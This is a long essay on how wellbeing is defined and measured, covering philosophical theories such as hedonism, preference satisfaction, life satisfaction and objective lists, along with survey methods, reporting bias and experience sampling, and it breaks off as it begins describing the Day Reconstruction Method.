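# Measuring wellbeing: feelings, preferences and life evaluations when people's reports are imperfect and the definition is unsettled

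## What it takes to measure wellbeing

Wellbeing is what is good for a person in itself. This definition excludes much of what people pursue, because it is useful only for what it brings. Wealth is the usual example, given in the Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2020). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry notes that this sense is wider than the everyday one, which mostly concerns health. It is also narrower than "good" in general, since a gift to charity may be morally good without being good for the giver. Wellbeing can also be negative, as it is for someone in unending agony.

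Measuring wellbeing requires distinguishing between the target (what the measure is meant to represent), its causes, and the measure itself. Suppose a man loses his job. The fall in his income is a cause. His days become gloomier and he stops thinking that his life is going well; one or both of these changes belong to the target, depending on what wellbeing turns out to be. The measure is the number he gives an interviewer, which is 5 on a question he answered with a 7 the year before.

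Wellbeing is easy to confuse with its measures and its causes because people use the same words for all three. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023) point out in *From Happiness Data to Economic Conclusions* that "happiness" can mean a feeling, the answer to a survey question, or whatever people ultimately try to maximise. Whether something is a cause of wellbeing or part of it also depends on one's theory. People who think that only feelings count value health because illness feels bad, while others consider health part of a good life in its own right. The OECD (2025), an organisation of mostly rich countries that publishes guidelines for national statisticians, includes income, health, safety and social connections in wellbeing, along with people's own assessments of their lives. That is a sensible list for a government to monitor, but it mixes wellbeing with its causes.

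### Feelings, judgements and preferences

One approach is to ask people how they feel. Psychologists call the experience of moods and emotions "affect", and on this approach a life goes well to the extent that pleasant affect outweighs unpleasant affect. A typical question, from Britain's Office for National Statistics, is "Overall, how happy did you feel yesterday?" People answer on a scale from 0 to 10.

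In another approach, people do the weighing themselves by giving a life evaluation, which is an overall rating of their own life. The same office asks for one with the question "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?" The polling company Gallup uses a ladder that the psychologist Hadley Cantril devised in 1965. People say which step they stand on, from 0 for the worst possible life for them to 10 for the best.

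Economists more often start from preferences, and count a life as going better the more the person gets of what they prefer. They usually infer preferences from what people buy or do, but they can also ask. *Teaching Happiness (Economics) in Your Dismal-Science Courses* (Cooper, Heffetz and colleagues, 2025) suggests a classroom exercise in which students rate from 0 to 100 how secure and how excited they have felt over the past year. The students then answer questions such as whether they would rather have one more point of security or one more point of excitement. Follow-up questions with larger amounts determine the rate at which each student would trade one for the other.

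Some philosophers hold that wellbeing involves more than feelings, preferences and life evaluations, and that things such as friendship or knowledge are good for a person whatever that person feels or wants.

Statisticians use the term subjective wellbeing for people's reports about their own lives. The OECD divides it into affect, life evaluation and eudaimonia. By eudaimonia, the OECD means the feeling that one is living well: that what one does is worthwhile, and that one is competent, autonomous and growing as a person. Britain's four standard questions cover all three components. They concern how satisfied people are with their lives, whether they feel the things they do are worthwhile, how happy they felt yesterday and how anxious they felt yesterday. Happiness and anxiety get separate questions because a person can feel a lot of both on the same day.

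The OECD's list does not include preferences. Benjamin and colleagues treat survey ratings as possible evidence about preferences, a looser connection that needs its own assumptions.

### A short history

Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher who founded utilitarianism, held in 1789 that wellbeing is a balance of pleasure over pain, and that the value of an experience depends chiefly on its duration and intensity. On that view, the wellbeing in a life can in principle be added up. The economist Francis Edgeworth argued that science could measure utility (the economists' word for the good a person gets) directly, as Colander (2007) recounts in *Retrospectives*. In 1881 Edgeworth imagined measuring this total with a "hedonimeter", a machine that would register the intensity of someone's pleasure from moment to moment.

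In the 1930s economists largely gave up trying to measure pleasure and pain, which are inside people's heads and especially hard to compare between people. Choices, however, can be observed. If a shopper takes tea when coffee costs the same, an economist can infer that the shopper prefers tea without knowing how either one feels to drink. Such rankings are enough for most of the theory of consumer demand, but they don't show whether tea does more for one shopper than for another, and they rely heavily on people choosing well. Kahneman and Krueger (2006), in *Developments in the Measurement of Subjective Well-Being*, grant that economists had good reasons for studying choices but also point to a large body of research in which people choose inconsistently and fail to learn from experience.

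Other disciplines had meanwhile been asking people directly how happy they were. Angner (2011), in *The evolution of eupathics*, shows that such questions are decades older than writers on happiness often suggest. In a study published in 1929, the social worker Katharine Bement Davis asked some 2,200 women whether they considered their lives, on the whole, happy or unhappy. In 1940 the sociologist Hornell Hart published a "Euphorimeter", a questionnaire with a scale modelled on the centigrade thermometer, on which zero marked the border between happiness and unhappiness and 100 marked the average person. By 1960 mental health researchers were asking a random sample of 2,460 American adults whether they were "very happy, pretty happy, or not too happy".

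The General Social Survey in the United States has included nearly the same question since 1972, and the Eurobarometer, which covers European Union countries, began in 1974. That year, the economist Richard Easterlin used such data to study whether economic growth makes people happier. Economists thus returned in the 1970s to a method that other researchers had never stopped using. They inherited questions that marriage researchers, psychologists and gerontologists had written for their own purposes, and Benjamin and colleagues see no particular reason why those questions should capture what economists mean by utility. According to Angner's history, researchers came to agree much more over time about how to measure wellbeing than about how to define it.

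### From an inner state to a number

All three approaches need a person to turn something inside them into an answer. A simple model describes the step:

R = r(h) + e

Here h is the inner state, which may be a feeling, a judgement about one's life or the strength of a preference. R is the score recorded in the data. The reporting function, r, is the rule by which a person turns the state into a number, and the researcher can't see it. The term comes from Oswald (2008), *On the Curvature of the Reporting Function*. Two people may be equally content, yet one reports 7 because she keeps 9 and 10 for weddings and births, while the other reports 9. Finally, e is error, which covers anything else that affects the answer that day, such as a bad night's sleep or a slip of the pen.

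The model helps separate different criticisms of survey data. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, distinguish three. Critics may doubt that the question captures the right h. They may doubt that r is the same for different people, or for one person in different years. Or they may accept both and doubt that each step on the scale stands for an equal amount of h. Evidence that settles one doubt can leave the others unresolved.

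Error does the least damage when it is random, pushing some answers up and others down with no pattern. Suppose random error typically throws one person's answer off by 2 points on a 0 to 10 scale (a standard deviation of 2). A single answer would then be nearly useless, but if people's errors are independent, the typical error in the average of n answers is only 2/√n. That is 0.2 points with 100 people and under 0.05 with 2,000. The OECD recommends samples of at least 2,000 people, and ideally 5,000 or more.

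Systematic bias pushes a whole group's answers in the same direction, either because the group uses a different reporting function or because its errors do not average out to zero. A larger sample makes the group's average more precise but does not remove the bias. Oswald's paper demonstrates this with height, which researchers can measure directly. He asked 219 students at Warwick University to mark on a line, from "very short" to "very tall", how tall they felt relative to their own gender. Within each sex, the marks followed real height closely, with correlations above 0.8. If the students had followed the instruction, men and women should also have had roughly the same average, but on a 0 to 10 coding the men averaged 6.0 and the women 4.9. Many of the students probably compared themselves with everybody instead of only their own gender.

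Reporting bias distorts comparisons mainly when it differs between the groups or surveys being compared, because a bias that everyone shares cancels when one average is subtracted from another. People report higher subjective wellbeing over the telephone than face to face, and in several studies they report the lowest scores on web forms. An office that moved its survey from telephone to web could therefore record a fall in wellbeing when none had occurred, which is why the OECD encourages statistical offices to estimate and publish such effects. Refusals can also bias the results. Only 17% of the people whom Britain's statisticians approached in early 2023 responded, and if unhappy people are less likely to respond, the average will be too high even in a large sample.

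Ordinary human limits lie behind much of this:

- Memory fades, and reports of feelings are more accurate, according to Kahneman and Krueger, when people make them close to the experience itself.
- Attention goes to whatever has just come up, so the OECD warns against asking about life satisfaction straight after questions on income, unemployment or crime.
- Foresight is weak, and Benjamin and colleagues note that choices are a poor guide where people cannot easily anticipate how they will adapt or what they will learn.
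- Introspection may flatter: when the educational psychologist Goodwin Watson questioned 388 graduate students for a study published in 1930, they tended to place themselves above average on every happiness item.
- People also use numbers differently, and *Identifying causal effects with subjective ordinal outcomes* (2022) cites evidence that those with less schooling more often pick the ends or the middle of a scale.

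### Reliability and validity

A measure is reliable if repeating it gives about the same result when nothing has changed. It is valid if it tracks what it is meant to measure. Noise makes a measure unreliable, and bias or measuring the wrong thing makes it less valid.

A measure can be reliable without being valid. Suppose a statistical office measured wellbeing by the income on people's tax returns. Two clerks reading the same return would record the same figure, as they would a month later, so the measure would be almost perfectly reliable. But it would record a cause of wellbeing rather than wellbeing itself. The figure would stay the same if a taxpayer's marriage collapsed, and it would rise if someone took a better-paid job and hated it.

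Reliability is the easier of the two to test. Krueger and Schkade (2008) asked people the same wellbeing questions twice, two weeks apart. According to Cooper and colleagues, the two sets of answers agreed well enough to support research. Some of the disagreement may reflect real changes in people's lives over the two weeks rather than error.

Validity is harder to establish, because nobody can observe a person's actual wellbeing and compare it with the score. Researchers instead check whether scores correlate with other things that should accompany wellbeing. In 1954 Herbert Goldings tried a direct and an indirect measure on 20 Harvard undergraduates. For the indirect measure, they rated the happiness of 30 ambiguous faces in photographs, on the theory that happy people would see happy faces. The ratings did not fit his expectations, and he abandoned the method. The students' direct reports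 of their own happiness agreed closely with the ratings that experienced judges gave them. The sample was tiny, but later studies with far more data have also found that self-reports agree with other evidence. Oswald and Wu (2010) found that the American states where people call themselves very satisfied also do well on objective advantages such as sunshine and coastline.

Checks like these are good evidence that the answers carry real information, but much weaker evidence about what the answers measure, because a measure of feelings and a measure of life satisfaction could both pass the sunshine test. The two are not interchangeable. Cooper and colleagues cite a 2015 statistical analysis in which different questions about life as a whole behaved like measures of one underlying thing, while pleasant and unpleasant feelings each behaved like something separate.

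These problems have not stopped countries from collecting data. When the OECD published its first guidelines in 2013, few of its member countries included subjective wellbeing in their official statistics. By 2023, according to the 2025 edition, close to 90% of them collected data on life satisfaction in nationally representative household surveys, and more than 80% did so every year. The OECD reports that official statisticians have largely settled on a standard life satisfaction question, but that countries still measure affect and eudaimonia in different ways.

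## Deciding what the measure should stand for

Life satisfaction has become the favourite measure of researchers and policymakers. In *Can I get a little less life satisfaction, please?*, Plant (2025) attributes this to the ease of collecting answers and to many researchers liking the idea that people should judge their own lives. Ease of collection doesn't show that wellbeing is life satisfaction, and the idea that people should judge their own lives needs an argument. If wellbeing is a matter of feeling good, or of getting what one wants, a life satisfaction score is at best a useful stand-in that will sometimes mislead.

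Philosophers compare theories of wellbeing mostly by imagining cases. Heathwood's *Happiness and Well-Being* describes one test, which is to imagine two lives that differ in a single respect and ask whether one is better for the person living it. Suppose a man lies in a coma for two days and then dies. In one version his body is otherwise healthy, and in the other he also has a slightly bruised kidney. He seems no better off with the healthy kidney, which suggests that health, though it is on the OECD's list, matters for what it brings rather than in itself. The test relies on intuition, and much of the argument over hedonism is about whether to trust such intuitions.

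### Hedonism

According to hedonism, every pleasant experience is good for the person who has it, every unpleasant one is bad for them, and nothing else is good or bad for anyone in itself. An experience's value depends on its intensity and duration, as Bentham held, and the wellbeing in a day or a life is the sum of these values. If value is intensity times duration, two hours at +3 and four hours at −1 add up to +2.

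Heathwood's examples of pleasant experiences include solving a crossword clue, biting into a cold plum and having a foot massage, and no single sensation seems common to them all. Heathwood concludes that the common element is the person's attitude of liking or wanting the experience while having it. So anyone measuring pleasure should look for interest and quiet contentment as well as laughter.

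The best argument for hedonism starts from the saying that what you don't know can't hurt you. It is hard to see how an event could make your life worse if you never learn about it and it never affects your experience. If wellbeing can change only when experience changes, it is natural to think that wellbeing consists of experience. Hedonists can also explain why friendship and knowledge seem good in themselves. These things bring pleasure so reliably that people may mistake a cause of wellbeing for a part of it, although Heathwood points out that this is an empirical claim and that hedonists need evidence for it.

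The best-known objection to the view that only experience matters comes from the American philosopher Robert Nozick, who in 1974 imagined a machine that could give people any experience they wanted. In his 1989 version, reproduced in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, you would plug in for the rest of your life and forget having done so. You would feel as if you were writing a great poem or loving someone who loved you back. Other people could plug in too, so nobody outside would need you. If only experience matters, you should accept. Most people refuse. When Dan Weijers presented Nozick's 1974 version, 84% of people refused, as did 71% of those who read a shorter version by Hindriks and Douven.

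Most people can be wrong about what is good for them, so these refusals don't prove hedonism false. The argument works better as an inference to the best explanation. Many people care about living in the real world even when an unreal one would feel better, and perhaps the best explanation is that contact with reality is good for them.

Felipe De Brigard, then a graduate student in philosophy, tested a rival explanation by turning the offer round. In this version, which The Chronicle of Higher Education describes, a stranger comes to your door and tells you that your whole life so far has taken place inside an experience machine. Would you like to leave? De Brigard asked undergraduates who had never studied philosophy, and varied what they learned about the real life waiting for them:

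| What the students learned about their real life | Chose reality |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 54% |
| They were inmates of a maximum security prison | 13% |
| They were multimillionaire artists living in Monaco | 50% |

If people valued reality above everything else, large majorities should have left in all three versions. De Brigard attributes the results to status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. Either plugging into the machine or leaving it would mean losing a familiar life. Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, defends the same explanation, citing research in which people weighed a loss about twice as heavily as an equal gain. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, still favours this explanation and adds that people may be avoiding risk.

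These results weaken Nozick's argument more than they support hedonism. De Brigard's samples were small. More importantly, 54% of the students who knew nothing about their real lives chose to leave, and people who cared only about pleasure and preferred the familiar would have had little reason to leave. Choosing to stay doesn't always reflect a bias, either. In Weijers's version, most of your friends and family turn out to be in machines or not to exist. A father who goes back into the machine for his daughter is attached to her, not to the status quo, and he isn't obviously seeking pleasure.

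Weijers later tried to remove the influence of familiarity by having people choose for a stranger who had already spent half his life in a machine and had enjoyed himself most there. *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (Rowland, 2017) reports that 54.5% of the 82 people chose the machine. Rowland then asked about two lives containing equal pleasure, one real and one in a machine, and more than 90% of people picked the real one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Rowland did not let them answer that the two lives were equally good. Choosing the real life in this version also means giving up no pleasure, so anyone with the slightest doubt about hedonism should choose it in case hedonism is false.

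The experience machine now looks more like a moderately strong argument against hedonism than the refutation philosophers long took it to be, and choosing feelings as the target of a measure is not an elementary mistake.

### Preference satisfaction

On the simplest preference-satisfaction theory, a person benefits whenever something they want comes about, and the more they want it, the more they benefit. The wellbeing in a life is again a sum. A preference counts as satisfied when what the person wants is the case, whether or not they feel satisfied. If you want it to be snowing in the mountains and it is, your preference is satisfied even if you never find out.

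Economists once used preferences as a visible stand-in for happiness, but came to treat them as wellbeing itself, as Bronsteen, Leiter and colleagues recount in *The Folk Theory of Well-Being*. In 1920 A. C. Pigou held that welfare consists of states of consciousness, and used desires only to put a money figure on them. Later economists dropped the part about consciousness.

The theory has a good argument of its own, which is that it respects the person's own view of what is worth having. The economist John Harsanyi wrote that "the ultimate criterion can only be his own wants and his own preferences". A climber who wants to reach the top of Everest wants the summit rather than the impression of it, and the theory takes her at her word. For the same reason, it can explain why most people would lose out by entering Nozick's machine. (The minority who would love to plug in would be better off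 inside, which some people find just as hard to accept.)

Some problems for the simple desire theory come from desires that rest on false beliefs, or that people have lowered to fit bad circumstances. But the theory has a problem even with well-informed and generous desires, as the philosopher Derek Parfit showed in 1984. Suppose you meet a stranger who has what people believe is a fatal disease. You feel sympathy and strongly want the stranger to recover. You never meet again, and the stranger later recovers without your ever hearing of it. The theory implies that your life has gone better, because you got what you wanted. That is hard to believe, since the recovery doesn't seem to have done anything for you.

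A popular response is to count only desires about one's own life. Your desire to quench your own thirst still counts, but your desire for the stranger's recovery does not, because that recovery is not part of your life. This gives the right answer in Parfit's case but leaves at least three difficulties.

- The boundary is vague. A mother's wish that her grown-up son should do well is about his life, but most mothers would say it is about theirs too.
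- The restriction seems to leave out real benefits. Heathwood badly wanted Tiger Woods to win the Masters golf tournament in 2019, and was delighted when he did. The desire was about Woods's life, so the delighted fan gains nothing on the restricted theory. A hedonist would have no trouble counting the delight.
- A desire can be about one's own life and still come true unnoticed. Suppose a man longs for his estranged brother to forgive him, and the brother does so but dies before telling anyone. The restricted theory counts this as a benefit to the man, although it reached him no more than the news of the stranger's recovery reached you.

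Heathwood would replace the restriction with a requirement of awareness, so that a satisfied desire benefits you only if you know you have got what you wanted. This deals with the cases of the stranger, the golf and the brother. Heathwood also considers requiring only that you believe you have got what you wanted, even if you are wrong. But a convincing illusion would then be as good as the real thing, which gives up much of what set the theory apart from hedonism.

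People give to strangers and say they would pay to protect forests they will never visit. Whether such preferences belong in a measure of their own wellbeing depends on which version of the preference theory the measurer has in mind. Observed choices and survey answers alone can't resolve this.

Adding up satisfied desires creates a further problem, which Parfit illustrated with another case. Someone injects you with a drug that is neither pleasant nor unpleasant. You then wake every morning with an intense desire for another dose, which a free supply lets you satisfy at once. Over 40 years you satisfy about 14,600 strong desires, which on the simple theory makes your life much better. Almost nobody would want such a life. Parfit suggested counting only global desires, which are desires about one's life, or some part of it, considered as a whole. This excludes your daily desires for the drug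 but includes your desire not to live as an addict.

### Life satisfaction

Judging one's life as a whole is also the central idea of life satisfaction theory. Its leading defender is the philosopher L. W. Sumner, whose *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* appeared in 1996. On Sumner's account, a life goes well for the person living it when that person is satisfied with it, provided the satisfaction is authentic. Authenticity has two conditions:

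1. The satisfaction must be informed. If someone is content only because they don't know that their partner is unfaithful, and would be deeply dissatisfied if they found out, their life is not in fact going well.
2. The satisfaction must be autonomous. It has to be the person's own, formed in the normal way and without manipulation.

The theory's main attraction is the authority it gives to the person whose life is being judged. Plant, in *Life satisfaction and its discontents*, an earlier draft of the 2025 paper, gives the example of a struggling artist. Poverty and rejection make her miserable, and she would feel better as an accountant, but she firmly judges that her life is going better as a painter. A hedonist would say she is mistaken, but many people will feel that it is her life and that nobody else is in a position to overrule her.

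The standard survey question, however, records how satisfied people are without checking whether they are well informed or have been manipulated, both of which matter in Sumner's theory. An office that cites the theory in support of its survey still has to argue that the raw answers are close enough to those people would give if they were well informed and not manipulated.

Plant first claims that life satisfaction theory is not really separate from the theory that counts only global desires. A theory of wellbeing should tell us what wellbeing consists in and why that is good for people. If being satisfied with one's life were good because it feels good, every other pleasure would count too, and the theory would become hedonism. The remaining explanation is that people are the authorities on what makes their own lives go well, which is also the reason for counting only global desires. Plant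 also argues that to judge how your life is going, you have to compare it with how you want it to go. The two theories therefore appear to be the same.

The philosopher Daniel Haybron distinguishes the two differently. He says preference satisfaction involves getting what you want, while life satisfaction involves thinking that you are getting it. Plant replies that some desire theories require only the belief, and that Sumner's information condition ties life satisfaction to the facts, so Haybron's distinction does not separate the two theories. This seems right about Sumner's version. It is less clear for ordinary judgements, because someone can rate her life highly by her neighbours' standards without ever having wanted what they admire. Plant doesn't claim to have proved that no difference exists, and the objections that follow don't depend on there being none.

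#### Reaching 10 by changing your mind

Suppose that yesterday you decided that the only thing that matters in your life is having studied some philosophy. You have studied some, so you concluded that your life could not be going better. Today you decide that all that matters is being King of England. You are not the King of England, so you conclude that your life could not be going worse. Plant's argument from this case runs as follows:

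1. On life satisfaction theory, your own judgement settles how well your life is going, whatever standard you use.
2. You can change your standard at any time and for any reason.
3. So your wellbeing can fall from the maximum to the minimum overnight, or rise just as far, when nothing in your life has changed except your opinion.
4. It follows that anyone could have the best possible life by deciding to judge it that way, without finding a better job or falling in love.
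5. That is absurd, so the theory is false.

Plant argues that the theory has to give the right result in imaginary cases too, just as hedonists have to face Nozick's experience machine, so a defender can't dismiss the case because nobody behaves like this. Besides, if the theory were true, people *should* behave like this, because it would be the easiest way to improve their lives.

Sumner's conditions don't help much. The would-be king has simply changed his mind about what matters. He has no false beliefs about his life, and nobody has manipulated him.

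The most promising defence is to require sincerity, because people can't choose what they truly believe to be important, any more than they can choose to believe that it is raining. Plant replies that someone might sincerely think their life is going well because Paris is the capital of France, and sincerity hardly makes this more plausible. People can also sincerely hold beliefs they wish to be rid of. Plant describes a gay man from a deeply religious family who can't stop believing that his actions are wrong, much as he would like to. If sincere beliefs determine how well a life is going, his is going badly, and he no longer has the final say in any sense he would welcome.

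Sincerity seems to answer part of the objection. It blocks step 4, because deciding to be satisfied is not the same as being satisfied, and it makes large swings much rarer. Someone who spends ten years learning to want less, and becomes sincerely content in the same small flat, doesn't look absurd, and many religious and philosophical traditions would call that success. But the man who is delighted about Paris is still a problem. The defender must either accept that his life could hardly be going better or set some rule about which standards make sense, and such a rule would take away the authority that made the theory attractive. So Plant's objection still holds, though in a weaker form than "no more effort than wishing".

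It also creates a difficulty that better survey methods can't fix. In the model R = r(h) + e, the would-be king's inner state h has moved from one extreme to the other, and the survey records it accurately. His reporting function r hasn't changed, and he has made no error.

#### Those who never judge their lives

Plant also objects that the theory leaves out too many creatures. If wellbeing consists in a judgement about one's life as a whole, anyone who can't make such a judgement has no wellbeing. That includes babies, most animals and some people with cognitive disabilities. Plant imagines an owner who sets fire to his dog to keep warm. The dog howls, but it has no view about how its life is going overall, so life satisfaction theory implies that nothing bad has happened to it.

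Sumner tried to avoid this by counting every creature that can find its life agreeable or disagreeable. But a dog can hate being on fire without having any opinion about its life, and feeling pain requires much less mental ability than assessing a whole life. A defender could instead ask how the dog would judge its life if it were able to. Plant points out that the judge would then be an imaginary, cleverer animal, and that one could equally ask what Mount Everest would think of being Mount Everest.

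A mixed theory does better. It could count feelings for everyone, and life satisfaction as well for those who are capable of it. Plant objects that this abandons the principle behind the life satisfaction theory, since pleasure would then be good for people whether or not they judge it to be. Some people will gladly accept that, but they can no longer say that a life satisfaction score captures all of anyone's wellbeing, so they need to measure feelings too.

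The exclusion matters more for a health service comparing treatments for newborn babies, for whom nobody can supply a life satisfaction score, than for a survey of adults. But adults can fall outside the theory too. Heathwood describes someone who lives in the moment and enjoys nearly all of it, but never thinks about life as a whole. When an interviewer asks this person to rate their life, they may be judging it as a whole for the first time.

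Plant is sympathetic to hedonism but recommends that researchers keep using life satisfaction data for now, while looking for a better measure.

### Objective lists

According to objective list theories, several things are good for a person, and at least some of them are good regardless of what that person feels or wants. The philosopher James Griffin's list, for example, consists roughly of accomplishment, autonomy, understanding, enjoyment and deep personal relations. Such lists often include pleasure, so the dispute with hedonists is about whether anything else belongs on them.

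Lists help explain why a contented life can still seem to be missing something. The philosopher John Rawls imagined a man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass in parks and on lawns. He enjoys it, wants nothing else and is presumably satisfied with his life, so it is hard to fault his life using the other three theories. With a list, one can say that he is short of friendship and accomplishment. Supporters of the other theories can reply that his life lacks meaning but that this doesn't make it bad for him, and it isn't obvious who is right.

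The usual objection to lists is that they count things as good even for people who have no use for them. Heathwood describes Ira, a happy autistic man who likes hiking, baseball and classical music and prefers to do everything alone. In his twenties he kept up some friendships because people had told him he should. He never enjoyed them, and they never got him anything else he wanted. When he finally let them lapse, he wondered why he hadn't done it sooner. If friendship is good for people regardless of their attitudes, those friendships made Ira's life better in one respect, which Heathwood thinks is clearly false.

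One possible answer is that Ira never had any friends, only the outward form of friendship, because friendship may require caring about the other person. This is plausible for friendship but doesn't work for everything on the lists. Heathwood also imagines a student who learns a lot of medieval Japanese history because she has read that knowledge is good for people. She certainly has the knowledge, though it never interests her and she never uses it.

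Another answer is that calling something good for a person doesn't mean recommending that it be forced on them. If autonomy is on the list, a government that pushed Ira into a social club would be taking away one good to supply another. This should ease the fear that officials will use the list to impose goods on people, but whoever measures wellbeing still has to decide whether Ira's score goes up when he makes a friend he doesn't want. A defender of the list can insist that it should, or can count friendship only for people who care about it, which concedes most of the argument.

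A list also needs weights. Heathwood thinks it is easy to see that a lick of a lollipop is worth less than understanding quantum mechanics for the rest of one's life. But an index needs weights for the hard comparisons too, and the theory does not supply them.

Most professional philosophers accept an objective list theory of wellbeing. In a survey that Bronsteen and colleagues cite, 53% accepted one, while 19% accepted a desire theory and 13% accepted hedonism; respondents could accept more than one theory. Ordinary people seem to lean towards hedonism. Bronsteen and colleagues asked 1,253 people recruited online to read about a man and rate how well his life had gone from 1 to 7. Describing him as happy instead of sad raised the average rating from 3.9 to 6.7. Describing him as highly accomplished instead of unsuccessful raised it from 5.4 to 6.7, and giving him the career he had always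 wanted instead of one he had never wanted raised it from 5.6 to 6.5. In a second experiment, happy characters who had not got the life they wanted averaged 5.6, while unhappy characters who had got it averaged 3.7.

So all three things mattered to people, and happiness mattered most. The size of the gap is harder to interpret because, as Bronsteen and colleagues acknowledge, nobody can check that "sad throughout his life" and "never wanted to be a painter" are equally large misfortunes. The stories also used professional success and fame as their "objective" goods, and these are not the most appealing examples. A story about losing all one's friends might have produced a different result.

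### One life under each theory

In an invented case, Ruth is 61 and runs a bookshop. She has good friends, likes her work and is cheerful on most days. Her husband is kind to her, but he has been having an affair for eleven years without her knowing. Nothing matters more to Ruth than a faithful marriage. She rates how she felt yesterday at 8 out of 10, which is typical for her, and her satisfaction with her life at 9. If she knew about the affair, she would rate her satisfaction at 4.

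| Theory | Ruth's score | Reason | What the measurer has to find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | 8 | Her days feel good | How she feels from day to day |
| Preference satisfaction | Perhaps 5 | She has most of what she wants, but not what she wants most | What she wants, how strongly, and whether she has it |
| Life satisfaction as surveys record it | 9 | That is her judgement | Her answer to one question |
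| Life satisfaction on Sumner's account | Perhaps 4 | Her judgement depends on a false belief | What she would answer if she knew the facts |
| Objective list | Perhaps 6 | She has friends, work and enjoyment, but not the marriage she thinks she has | The facts about her life, and a weight for each good |

The scores of 5 and 6 are only illustrations, because they depend on how much weight the marriage gets. On the version of preference satisfaction that requires only that Ruth believe her preferences are met, she would score about as high as she does under hedonism.

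Ruth herself can report only the 8 and the 9. The other scores depend on something she doesn't know and no interviewer is likely to discover. This is a strong practical reason to ask people about their feelings or satisfaction, but it is not evidence that those are the right things to measure. Ordinary opinion gives those measures some support. In experiments by Markus Kneer and Daniel Haybron, which Bronsteen and colleagues summarise, people rated the life of a man who was cheerful only because he didn't know that his family and friends despised him. Their ratings depended mainly on how he felt, although the deception counted for more when they were asked whether he had a "good life" than when they were asked whether he was "happy".

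The theories also differ on when Ruth is harmed. Suppose a neighbour tells her about the affair in March. Her daily mood drops from 8 to 4, and her answer to the satisfaction question drops from 9 to 4. To a hedonist, the neighbour has seriously harmed her, unless the truth leads to happier years. On Sumner's account, her life was already at 4 in February, and she has only found out. On a preference-satisfaction theory, the marriage was as bad for her before March as after it, and any new loss comes from the frustration of her other wants, such as not being miserable. On a list that includes understanding, she has gained something. A statistical office that relied on either of the scores Ruth can report would date the harm to March, eleven years after the affair began.

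## Measuring how people feel from moment to moment

Ruth's 8 out of 10 is a single rating for a whole day in which she opened the shop, argued with a supplier, had lunch with a friend and read in bed. If wellbeing consists only in the balance of pleasant over unpleasant experience, her wellbeing that day depends on how each part of it felt and how long it lasted. A hedonic measure therefore has to add up how people feel from moment to moment.

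### What has to hold for the sum to make sense

*Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) is the modern version of Bentham's arithmetic. It separates decision utility, the weight an outcome has in someone's choices, from experienced utility, how pleasant or unpleasant the outcome is to live through. Its example is a man with severe amnesia who owns two toasters. One works normally, and the other gives him a shock when he takes out the toast. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he doesn't mind which toaster he uses. An economist who watched only his choices would conclude that the two are equally good for him, although his gasp when he is shocked shows that they aren't.

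The basic quantity is instant utility, the pleasantness or unpleasantness of a single moment. Plotted against time, it makes a curve that runs above zero when the person feels good and below zero when they feel bad. The total utility of an episode is the area between the curve and the zero line, with the parts below the line counting as negative:

U = ∫ u(t) dt

Here u(t) is instant utility at time t. For a day divided into episodes, you multiply each episode's rating by its length and add the results. But the total is meaningful only under certain conditions, which the 1997 paper sets out as axioms.

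Weighting ratings by duration requires a scale with a true zero. Suppose someone rates an hour at the theatre at 5 and two hours in a park at 2. Multiplying each rating by the number of hours gives the theatre 5 and the park 4. If the researcher had numbered the same scale from 2 upwards instead of from 0, the ratings would be 7 and 4, and the park would score higher, 8 to 7, although the person's feelings are the same. The problem disappears when two episodes last equally long, because the shift adds the same amount to both. Kahneman and colleagues think a natural zero exists and compare it to temperature. If you put each hand in a pail of warm water, one pail warmer than the other, both hands will eventually feel neither hot nor cold. The neutral feeling is the same even though the water temperatures differ.

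The units must also be comparable. Two hours at 3 equal one hour at 6 only if a 6 is twice as far from neutral as a 3. If people can only rank their moments from worse to better, a weaker theorem applies, in which total utility is the sum over time of v(u), where v converts each rating u into an amount. The function v is zero for a neutral moment and never falls as the rating rises, but the axioms don't otherwise determine its shape, so the researcher has to find it some other way. The person must also use the scale consistently throughout, which is likely to fail, according to the paper, when comparing someone's experiences as a baby and as an adult.

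Each rating must reflect everything about the moment that affects its value. A strenuous walk is less pleasant after a morning of tennis than after a morning at a computer. This is not a problem as long as the rating of the walk reflects the tiredness.

The final and most disputable condition is that every moment counts equally whenever it occurs. Economists commonly accept that a rational person may give the future less weight than the present. The reply in the 1997 paper is that discounting reflects the position of someone choosing now, whereas the total need not be judged from any particular date. Another objection is that many people would prefer a life that starts badly and gets better to one with the same hours in reverse order. On this account they are mistaken, unless the improvement brings extra pleasure, such as hope, which the ratings already include.

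None of this commits anyone to hedonism, because the paper applies its theory only where someone has already made a separate value judgement that experience is the relevant standard. It says the set of such cases is "certainly not" empty.

### Sampling moments at random

Edgeworth's imaginary hedonimeter registered pleasure without a break. Experience sampling makes do with a random selection of moments:

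1. The researcher picks random times during the person's waking hours. A beeper used to give the signal, and now a phone usually does.
2. At each prompt, the person records where they are, what they are doing and how they feel.
3. The researcher averages the ratings. Activities that take up more of the day turn up in more of the prompts, so the average already reflects how long each one lasted.

Statistics Canada tried this in 2021, according to the OECD. An app prompted people up to five times a day for thirty days and asked how happy, anxious, relaxed, focused and in control of their emotions they felt. That makes at most 150 moments per person. If someone's happiness typically varies by 2 points around their own average, the typical error in the estimated average is about 0.9 points after five answers and 0.16 after 150. (This supposes that the moments are independent. Bad moods last,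 so the real errors are somewhat larger.)

The main advantage of experience sampling is that it hardly relies on memory. Its main drawback is the constant interruption, and it can also miss brief events. A ten-minute quarrel every evening takes up about 1% of a person's waking time, so only one or two of 150 prompts would fall during it. People also don't answer while they are driving, arguing or having sex. If the moments they miss are unusually good or bad, the average will be wrong, and sending more prompts won't correct it.

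Having to report a feeling might also change it. Kahneman and colleagues cite several experiments from the 1990s in which reporting feelings in real time made little or no difference to how people judged the episode afterwards. But those episodes lasted minutes, and being interrupted for a month to report feelings may affect people differently.

### Reconstructing yesterday

The Day Reconstruction Method gives up some immediacy in order to cover the whole day. Kahneman, Krueger and colleagues (2004), in *The Day Reconstruction Method (DRM)*, give the full questionnaire. A respondent works through it in this order:

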